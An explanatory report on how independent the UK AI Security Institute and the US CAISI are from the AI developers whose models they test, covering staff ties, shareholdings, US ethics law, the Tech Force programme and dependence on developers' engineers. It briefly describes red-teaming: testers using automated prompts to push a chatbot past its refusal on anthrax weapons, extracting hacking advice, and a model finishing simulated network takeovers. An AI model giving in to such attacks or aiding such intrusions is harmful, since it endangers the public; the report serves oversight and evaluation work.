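# Independence of government AI testers from the developers they evaluate

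## Who tests AI models for governments, and what would make them independent?

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its developer, the company that builds it, releases it to the public. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Since 2023 the British and American governments have also set up their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI). Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so they test by agreement, with access that the developer grants and sometimes with help from its engineers. Some of their senior staff also came from these companies. These ties make it reasonable to question how impartial the results are.

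### What a pre-deployment test is for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) made the case for government testers in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding paper. It observed that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. It saw a role for government in running evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It also argued more narrowly that some tests touch on national security and need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The department listed four things to test for: capabilities that would help someone misuse a model (in cybercrime or weapons work, for instance), harms to society, weaknesses in the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer adds to limit misuse), and behaviour that might lead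 people to lose control of the model.

In *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Satariano and Mozur (2026) describe a test at AISI's London office. Four specialists tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a recent version of ChatGPT. AISI passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

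The developer is the first to use the results, followed by ministers and security agencies, and the public sees whatever the tester publishes. AISI published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced it. No one issues a certificate. The founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left responsibility for release decisions elsewhere, in practice with the developer. American testers have no more say. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and a sister model, Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

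A government test can mislead people even when no decision depends on it. When developers release a new model, they publish documents that list the vulnerabilities AISI found, and readers will naturally take some comfort from a government's involvement. That comfort is false if the test was lenient. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for a general principle of "trust but verify", under which policy should draw on the industry's expertise and also have robust ways to verify its safety claims independently.

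### The two testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places AISI under the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. AISI's website is out of date and still describes it as a directorate, or internal division, of its old department. The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its current name in February 2025.

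The AI Security Institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. It reports funding of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, and it has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Satariano and Mozur give its funding as £360m, or about $480m, which must be a total over several years. At their exchange rate, the annual budget is roughly $88m. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, run the institute, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

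CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early in President Trump's second term. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it is still better known as CAISI. Its role is based on executive instructions. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (2025) cites Lutnick's designation of the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing frontier AI, along with seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan. As of July 2026 no law set out its role, but a House committee had approved a bill that would do so and authorise $20m a year.

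Published accounts of CAISI's budget differ. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put it at $10m a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figure for each of the past three fiscal years. Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15m because it included half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund, so it put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. It also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff. If AISI has little more than a hundred people, CAISI has a few dozen. CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director is filling in.

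The two have similar powers. Neither has anything like the European Union's legal authority to demand access to a model, and no American company or agency has a legal duty to act on what CAISI reports. Both rely on voluntary agreements. CAISI's ties with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement was soon taken down. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), White House officials told CAISI to remove it that same month, while the administration was still completing an executive order on AI. The relationships seem to have survived,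 since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed all five companies in August.

AISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026). It has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

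### What independence means

Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished two kinds of independence, and both apply to AI testing. Independence in fact is freedom from actual bias, while independence in appearance is freedom from ties that would lead an informed outsider to suspect bias, whether or not it exists. A tester who owns shares in a developer may score its model honestly, but anyone who learns of the shares has reason to discount the score. Conversely, a tester with no ties may report a distorted result because the developer offered only a version of the model that it had set up to perform badly.

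*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition with three necessary conditions. Evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep testing. CAISI looks weak on the third condition, whatever its relations with developers, because it has neither a statute nor a permanent head.

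The independence of government AI testing can depend on five things: the testers, their funding, their access to the model, the technical means of running tests, and control over publication. A tester can be independent in four of these respects but not the fifth.

Staff ties to developers are an obvious possible source of bias. In the best-known case, the White House asked Collin Burns to resign as CAISI's director in April 2026, four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, attributes the removal to the discovery that he had worked for Anthropic. Nobody reported that he had skewed a test, so the problem was at most an appearance of bias, and perhaps not even that. Transformer ascribes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and notes that Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at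 OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. Past employment at a developer evidently did not disqualify someone by itself. The episode shows that a tester can quickly lose its leader over such a tie when officials decide case by case.

A tester's financial independence depends on who can withdraw its funding. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but a technology company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. Developers cannot withdraw public budgets, but these can still be too small, and a tester that cannot afford its own experts will rely more on the developer's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the specialists CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI, and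 none credited to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable. The difference may reflect a shortage of specialists at CAISI, but it is not conclusive, because some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Without access, AISI could not have tested the model before release even with ideal staff and unlimited funds.

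A tester's independence also depends on its technical means, which are less visible. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone. But in their study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. A government tester can depend on a developer much as Kenya depended on other institutes. Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and only the company can prepare such a version if it keeps the model's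 inner workings to itself.

The clearest failure over publication came in June 2026, when Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models. No developer is known to have asked for this, and OpenAI was urging the administration at the time to preserve CAISI's role.

Independence from the developer and independence from the tester's own government require different remedies. A rule that keeps former employees away from their old company's models would not stop a minister from withholding a report, nor would moving a tester to another department fix a test that the developer's engineers set up. CAISI has become more exposed to its own government since the summer. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials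 told the Associated Press that staff had received requests to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in that story fear that the administration could soften findings to please the technology industry, in which case developers would gain influence through political control. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

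OpenAI's support for CAISI gives some reason to doubt that the agency is a strict tester, since companies may lobby for a body they expect to be lenient. But a company also has ordinary reasons to prefer a technical agency to security officials who might delay a release.

### Two weapons inspectorates

Rules to keep inspectors independent of the parties they inspect are much older than AI testing. Two international bodies that check compliance with arms treaties have the most developed rules.

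The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises open only the facilities they volunteer. The IAEA employs the inspectors and recruits them from its member states. They compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they count and measure on site, take samples, and examine the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. The inspected party is legally the state, even where a private utility owns the reactor.

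The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has done the equivalent job for the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors, also staff of the organisation, watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles until the United States finished destroying the last of them in 2023. They also visit commercial chemical plants to confirm that nobody is using toxic chemicals for prohibited purposes. These visits are perhaps the closest parallel to AI testing, because a public inspector enters a private firm that has trade secrets to protect and knows its own processes far better than the inspector does.

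Both inspectorates have had decades to address the problems that AISI and CAISI now face. People qualified to inspect a nuclear plant have often trained in a country's nuclear industry, and inspectors need entry, records and samples from the party whose honesty they are checking. Member states responded by writing rules on who may inspect, who may object to an inspector, and how to verify what the host supplies.

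The main difference is that the IAEA and the OPCW inspect states under treaty. A state that turns away inspectors it has agreed to admit breaches an international obligation, and other governments can take up the matter. Anthropic's arrangement with AISI is voluntary, so the company could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI without breaching any such obligation. A rule that works for the IAEA or the OPCW because a treaty backs it would need a statute or a binding contract to work for AI testing.

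## Can people with ties to an AI company test its models?

Many people who can test advanced AI models learned how at a company that builds them, so government testers recruit from the industry they examine. AISI's employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Recruits may have one or more of four ties to a developer. They may be on secondment, working for the government temporarily while keeping a job at the company or a right to return to it. They may own its shares, have worked there in the past, or hope to work there later. Some of these ties could distort a test more than others, and some are much easier to remove.

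### How a tie could bias a test

Testers use their own judgement when they choose tests, interpret results and write reports. With only a few weeks before a release, a team can try only some of the possible attacks on a model, and someone who wanted the model to do well could leave out the most promising ones. Results are often ambiguous. If a chatbot gives half of a dangerous recipe, the tester must decide whether that counts as a failure. If an AI agent fails to break into a network, she must decide whether it lacked the ability or whether her elicitation (the prompting, tools and engineering used to draw out what a model can do) was poor. In the report, she decides how serious to call a weakness and whether to mention it in the summary. A tester with ties to the developer could make all of these decisions in good faith and still favour the developer each time.

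Secondment, in which a developer lends an employee to the government, probably carries the most risk because it usually brings the other ties too. A secondee's next promotion depends on managers at the developer, who may read her report. She also knows the developer's own tests and may default to them, so the government would repeat the company's work and miss the same problems.

Shares, more than other ties, give a tester a financial stake in her findings. A severe finding could delay a product or put off customers, which would lower the value of her shares. Unvested shares, which an employee receives in instalments while she stays at the company, also give her a reason to remain on good terms with it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, resigned two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing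 up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon was not a government tester, but a tester who still held such equity would have a financial interest in the developer's valuation.

Former employees who hold no shares in the company still have friendships, habits of thought and sometimes grudges from their time there. When a result is unclear, a tester who knows the people who trained a model may give it the benefit of the doubt, while one who resigned in protest might judge it more harshly. This tie seems most likely to affect how a tester interprets results, and it should weaken as colleagues leave and the company replaces its models.

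The prospect of a later job can affect testers who have never worked in the industry. It is also hard to police, because a tester has nothing to declare until she starts talking to an employer. She may soften a report to avoid offending a company that might hire her. But developers also hire people to attack their own models, and finding serious flaws is a good way to impress them, so the direction of the bias is not obvious. Economists have measured similar effects among other officials, such as patent examiners. People in AI policy do move quickly from government to industry. Dean Ball, who had been advising the White House on emerging technology but did not test models, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

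### What American law forbids

American law has separate rules for financial interests, outside pay, former employers and later jobs. CAISI's federal employees are subject to all of them.

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, prohibits a federal employee from working on a matter in which she has a financial interest. It also counts the interests of an outside employer and of any company with which she is negotiating or has arranged a job. A tester on leave from a developer would therefore have to stay out of tests of its models even if she owned none of its shares. The usual remedy is recusal, which means taking no part in the matter. An employee who owns shares could also sell them, or her agency could grant a waiver if it judged the interest too small to affect her work.

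A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 209, prohibits anyone other than the government from paying a federal employee for her government work. Both the payer and the recipient commit a crime if they break it. The ban applies only to payments for that work, so a pension from an old employer is normally acceptable, but a bonus from a company for joining CAISI would not be.

Past employment falls under 5 CFR 2635.502, an ethics regulation on the appearance of partiality. It covers, among others, any organisation that employed the official within the past year. If that organisation is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality, she should not take part unless her agency authorises it. The agency may weigh its need for her against the doubts her participation would raise. A pre-deployment test of one company's model would probably count as such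 a matter, so a researcher who joined CAISI from OpenAI would normally leave OpenAI's models to colleagues for a year. After that, her old job is no longer in itself a reason for recusal under the regulation.

The rules on jobs after government service mostly limit what former officials may do for a new employer, and leave them fairly free to choose one. Under 18 U.S.C. § 207, former officials may not lobby the government on certain specific matters from their time in office. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf. The law firm Wiley summarises these limits in *Mitigating contractor risks from hiring federal employees on "deferred resignation"*, along with a stricter rule for officials who handle government purchasing. For one year, those officials may not accept any pay from a contractor whose work they approved or oversaw.

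The stricter rule does not seem to apply to testers, because they buy nothing from developers. A tester could finish evaluating a developer's model, resign, and start work there the following week, as long as she had recused herself once job talks began. This looks like an oversight, because a favourable report on a frontier model may be worth more to its developer than many government contracts.

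### The US Tech Force

Under an American programme launched in December 2025, company employees can be seconded to government while holding shares in their employer and expecting they may return to it. The federal Office of Personnel Management planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, each for one or two years. Most would be early in their careers, but their managers would come largely or entirely from partner companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Roughly thirty companies had joined by early 2026, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google's public-sector business. Four of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI, or their parent companies, could therefore nominate staff.

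A nominee from a partner company applies to OPM, and an agency then hires and pays her. Salaries range from $135,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce*. She takes unpaid leave from the company or resigns, and works on projects that the agency's leaders choose. If she is on leave, she keeps her equity and can return to the company afterward. The partner companies have also promised to consider other Tech Force members for jobs when their terms finish, so a recruit straight from university also has some reason to please them.

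Section 209 was an obstacle to this plan. Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest over several years. If these continued to vest while an engineer worked for the government, prosecutors might treat them as illegal outside pay. OPM asked the Justice Department for its view, and on 3 March 2026 the department concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the vesting of previously earned units does not generally violate the statute.

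The lawyers considered a hypothetical case in which "Company A", a large and diversified public company, awarded an employee stock in December 2024, to vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. In January 2026 she took unpaid leave to spend a year at a federal agency. The only condition for vesting was that she remain employed by Company A, which she did, at least formally.

To decide whether the stock was payment for government work, the department used six factors from its earlier opinions:

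- whether the company and the agency have substantial dealings
- whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf
- whether the company has expressed an intention to pay for government service
- whether the circumstances suggest another motive for the payment
- whether the company gives the same benefit to people who do not work for the government
- whether the payment depends on government service

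The department gave most weight to timing and equal treatment. Company A had set the amount and the vesting schedule before anyone discussed government service, and the shares would have vested in the same way if she had kept working there or taken leave for another reason. The department warned that new stock granted during her year in government, or a discretionary grant made close to her nomination, could break the law in some circumstances. Its lawyers advised OPM to have companies settle any discretionary grants before nominating anyone. They also saw a possible problem if staff on government leave received better benefits, such as health insurance, than staff on leave for other outside work.

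The opinion is a poor guide for AI testing because several of its assumptions do not fit. OPM had asked the department to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company, so the opinion does not settle how section 208 would apply to such matters. The imaginary employee worked on self-contained technology projects and had no role in policy, whereas a tester's report is an obvious way to influence what the government thinks of her employer. The department also noted that dealings between company and agency could be a problem if the agency was small and its contract with the company was large. CAISI is small, and although its testing agreements are not purchases, much of its work involves dealing with five companies.

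The lawyers also declined to consider stock in start-ups, where pay policies are less settled. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time and made nearly all their money from AI. They resemble Company A much less than Microsoft does. For a company with unusually strong links to one agency, the department suggested not granting leave to work there, as a precaution rather than a legal requirement.

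The ethics lawyers quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* were mainly worried about section 208. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said that an official who held AI stock while advising on AI would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Without knowing what the recruits would do, he doubted that recusal would be easy. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked whether the recruits would steer government decisions to benefit their private employers. She also noted that the government had recently pushed out thousands of its own technologists. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer a recruit working for two at once would be more loyal to.

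OPM's director, Scott Kupor, opposed making recruits forfeit deferred compensation. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) called the idea "unworkable" because almost anyone worth recruiting from industry has such compensation. He saw no reason to treat stock earned in earlier years as payment for government service. In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, he acknowledged the risk of conflicts but argued that the government had too often let a small risk outweigh a large benefit. He promised safeguards, such as OPM not putting former private-sector employees in a position to make purchasing decisions.

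The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kupor has a good argument that stock someone already owns is not a salary for new work, but the critics were mainly concerned about what an official might do while holding it. OPM's answer to that concern was recusal, and whether recusal is enough depends on the job. An engineer from OpenAI who rebuilds a payments system at the Treasury can probably avoid matters that affect OpenAI, but someone who tests AI models would find that much harder. Kupor's example of a safeguard applies to purchasing decisions, which testers do not make, so it would not help here.

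OPM may not have intended the programme for AI testing. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the published list of project types did not include evaluation, though it thought such work would fit well and might attract better recruits. Kupor plans more exchange programmes, and the Justice Department's reasoning also covers employers and recruits outside technology if their circumstances are similar. A future programme could therefore send developers' employees to CAISI without a new ruling on their stock.

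It is unclear whether a developer has ever seconded an employee to a testing team at AISI or CAISI. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, mentions secondments only in a note that benefits may differ for people on them, and it names no organisation that has sent anyone. Press accounts of AISI's staff describe people who left developers to join it, but do not identify anyone on secondment. This is only weak evidence that no developer has seconded anyone, because a short secondment to a technical team would attract little attention. The two bodies could settle the matter by publishing a list of their secondees and the organisations that sent them.

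### British rules and Ian Hogarth's shares

British rules rely more on disclosure and on what each department arranges. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare shareholdings and other business interests that they could use their position to further, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. People on secondment from outside are expected to meet the same standards of conduct as permanent staff, although they still have another employer. When officials leave, the Business Appointment Rules allow the government to attach conditions to a new job for up to two years, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules are stricter than American law in that they can delay the move itself, but they are difficult to enforce once an official has left.

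The best-documented British case is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic who became chair of AISI's predecessor, a government taskforce, in June 2023. As a board-level appointee, he had to declare any interests, his own or his close family's, that might conflict with his public duties or appear to. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he and the department's most senior official agreed.

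Hogarth agreed not to hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. This covered four of his investments: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold all but his Stability AI shares, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold a stake in Faculty, although the department had not required it. The parties fixed the sale price at the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so nothing he learned or did in office could increase what he received.

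Hogarth also agreed not to take part in purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, or pass non-public information from his government role to outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope.

Hogarth gave up a large gain by selling his stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion, about 225 times as much. His stake would have grown by less than that, because part of the increase is money from new investors. He told the newspaper the choice was "expensive" but right.

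These terms deal well with the shares. The fixed price is particularly useful for private companies, whose shares have no daily market price and may be worth far more a few months later. The promise about information is weaker because it depends on Hogarth keeping separate what he learns in two closely related jobs. The department also negotiated these terms with a chair, who oversees the institute but does not score models. A tester has more direct influence on results, even with a much smaller holding. A standard rule for testers would be better than negotiating with each of them.

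### Recruits from the developers

Several of AISI's senior people came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in May 2026, had worked on governance at OpenAI. By January 2025 the institute had hired well-known researchers from the two companies, whom TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described as "poached".

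No public evidence suggests that these recruits were lenient with their former employers. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's Gemini. This makes crude favouritism unlikely but doesn't rule out subtler bias, because a lenient tester could report some flaws and miss or play down others, and AISI keeps much of its research private.

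The American case, involving Collin Burns, is harder to interpret because the accounts conflict. Burns had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. According to an anonymous account that MeriTalk took from the Washington Post, the White House forced him out in April 2026 over his time at Anthropic. In the official account, he was not dismissed. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

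The two accounts could describe the same events, since a new director may still be filling in forms during his first days at work. Months later, the Associated Press also wrote that the centre had hired and fired a director within days. Only the anonymous account gives a reason for the change, and the circumstances make it plausible. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

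If the government removed Burns because of his Anthropic job, it went well beyond its own conflict rules. Those rules would have let him sell any Anthropic shares and leave Anthropic's models to a deputy for a year. This would have been awkward, because the centre he headed works with only five developers, but possible. Neither account mentions shares or recusal. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains the decision better than a concern about lenient testing. If officials can remove testers because they dislike their former employers, testers may learn to be harsh towards those companies and gentle with others.

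### Is the expertise worth the ties?

One argument for hiring from developers is that few people know how to get the most out of a frontier model, and the government cannot match what developers pay. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Former insiders also know where a company is likely to have cut corners and what a poorly prepared test version looks like. Without them, testers would need more help from the developer's own engineers, so a strict ban on past ties could make testers more dependent on the companies.

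Someone who gives up most of her income to test models for the government is probably not motivated mainly by money. We can't infer the same about a secondee whose stock continues to vest, because she loses some salary for a year or two but keeps much of the rest of her pay.

Recusal is easy to manage when a tester has ties to only one company and the team is large. AISI is large enough to find someone else to examine OpenAI's models for a year. CAISI is much smaller and may have only one or two specialists in a field such as biological weapons. If one of them must step aside, the centre may have to choose between a test by someone with a conflict of interest and a poor test. The American regulation lets an agency authorise the specialist to take part despite the conflict. A sensible condition would be that a colleague without ties writes the conclusions and the report discloses the arrangement.

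Selling shares removes the financial interest entirely without taking anyone off a project. The objection is that it deters recruits, since few people would willingly do what Hogarth did, but the government can reduce the cost. American officials whose agencies require them to sell assets can often defer the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved funds. Unvested shares are more difficult because the employee does not own them yet and cannot sell them. She can forfeit them, or the company can speed up the vesting so that she can sell. The Justice Department has approved at least one agreement to speed up vesting for a federal employee, in a case where the company had made similar agreements with other former staff.

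A cooling-off period, during which a departing tester may not work for a developer, would hurt recruitment the most. Some staff at AISI call their time there a "tour of duty" and presumably expect to return to industry. A ban limited to companies whose models they had tested might still cover most employers in a versatile tester's field, because AISI tests models from all the leading developers. The government could pay testers' salaries during the ban, as some companies do when staff leave for a competitor, but a ban of six months or a year would still put off some good candidates. A less burdensome first step would be to require testers to report any approach from a developer immediately, and to have a colleague review their recent work on that developer's models.

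On balance, past employment at a developer seems acceptable if the tester has sold her shares and stays away from her old employer's models for a year. Such a tester has most of the expertise and the least continuing interest in the company. Current employment at a developer is much harder to justify for someone who scores models. Current employees have little expertise that a recent leaver would lack, and recusal works badly for them, as the following case shows.

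### A tester with unvested shares

Suppose a developer awarded an engineer $600,000 of stock in December 2024, to vest in twelve quarterly instalments of $50,000. In January 2026 she takes a year's leave to join CAISI as a tester. By then $200,000 has vested and she has sold that stock. Another $200,000 will vest during her year in government, and the last $200,000 after she returns to the developer.

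CAISI first assigns her to her employer's new model. If she finds a serious flaw, the company may delay the release and its shares may fall. A 5% fall would cost her $20,000 on the $400,000 still to vest, which is more than a tenth of a year's pay on the Tech Force scale. She might also have to explain the finding to her managers the following January. Section 208 requires her to step aside because she has a financial interest and the company is still her employer, so CAISI gives the model to someone else.

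CAISI then assigns her to a rival's model, and her incentives reverse. A damaging report could send the rival's customers to her employer. If that raised her employer's share price by 1%, she would gain $4,000. The sum is smaller and less certain, but it gives her a reason to be harsh, and people could easily mistake her harshness for diligence.

The law is less clear about this second assignment. Section 208 applies when a matter would have a direct and predictable effect on her finances or her employer's, and government lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether testing a competitor's model has such an effect. The answer might depend on the employer, since one model's success or failure would hardly affect the shares of a diversified company like Microsoft but could matter a good deal to a company that sells little except AI. OPM told the Justice Department to assume recusal from any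 matter affecting the home company. Because the industry has so few leading developers, such recusals could cover almost every test CAISI runs, leaving her very little to do.

Money is only part of the problem with her testing the rival's model. She would learn what an unreleased product can do and how its safeguards fail, and within a year she would be back at a competitor. Even if she sincerely promised to keep this secret, she could not forget which approaches had worked. The rival might reasonably refuse to let her test its model, and it would be free to do so because it gives CAISI access voluntarily.

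Most of these difficulties would disappear if she instead resigned from the developer and it sped up her vesting so that she could sell everything before she joined. She could start testing the rival's model immediately, but would have to wait a year before testing her former employer's. That wait might be two years, because a separate federal ethics rule imposes a longer recusal on officials who received an unusual payment from a former employer before entering government.

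## How far do testers depend on the developer's engineers?

Even a tester who has never worked for a developer and owns no shares in it needs its help to test an unreleased model. The model usually stays on the developer's computers. Someone at the company has to choose a version, open an account, turn safeguards off and explain why a request failed. An error at any of these steps, or a choice that favours the developer, can change the result, sometimes without the tester noticing.

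The developer's engineers have to supply nearly all of what AISI says it needs from developers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024 after its first year of testing, lists a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further on particular tasks. AISI also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's staff and the results of the company's own evaluations.

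### Which checkpoint?

A developer saves many checkpoints while training a model and may keep adjusting it up to and after its release. A pre-deployment test has to use a checkpoint that exists when testing starts. In 2024 AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final model, but it did not yet know how to define or check the resemblance.

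The developer decides which checkpoint to send. Before release, a tester cannot tell whether the company had a stronger checkpoint ready, and if she reaches the model only over the internet, she cannot confirm which checkpoint she is testing. A company might send an older checkpoint because it was the only one ready for outsiders or because it looked safer, and the tester could not tell which reason applied. After release, she can run the same tasks on the public version and see whether the scores match.

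AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how much the choice could matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial control systems.

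In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI commented that later versions of one model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates of what the most advanced AI can do.

AISI's first results on Anthropic's Mythos model were probably out of date when it published them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partner companies on 7 April. AISI's first report came out the following week but apparently described the early checkpoint. Some commentators had argued that Mythos was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes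 part of the disagreement to tests of the early checkpoint.

Anthropic probably sent the early checkpoint because AISI began testing before the better version was ready. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted its model to look weak, and a weak result would have undercut its public claim at the time that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

AISI's figures do not prove that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones, because ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few. The newer one succeeded six times and the earlier one three times. If the two were equally capable, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37). Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

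The uncertainty about each checkpoint is also large. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. Cooling Tower adds only a little evidence. If the early checkpoint failed ten out of ten attempts there, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.21.

If two checkpoints had true success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 50 attempts with each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, so 50 attempts could use up to 5 billion. To run that many tokens through the developer's servers, a tester needs the developer's agreement as well as money and time.

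Other evidence makes a real improvement likely. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the April version roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It placed the early version close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of that trend. AISI's simulations are among those benchmarks and contributed much of the jump, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

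### Access to the model, with and without safeguards

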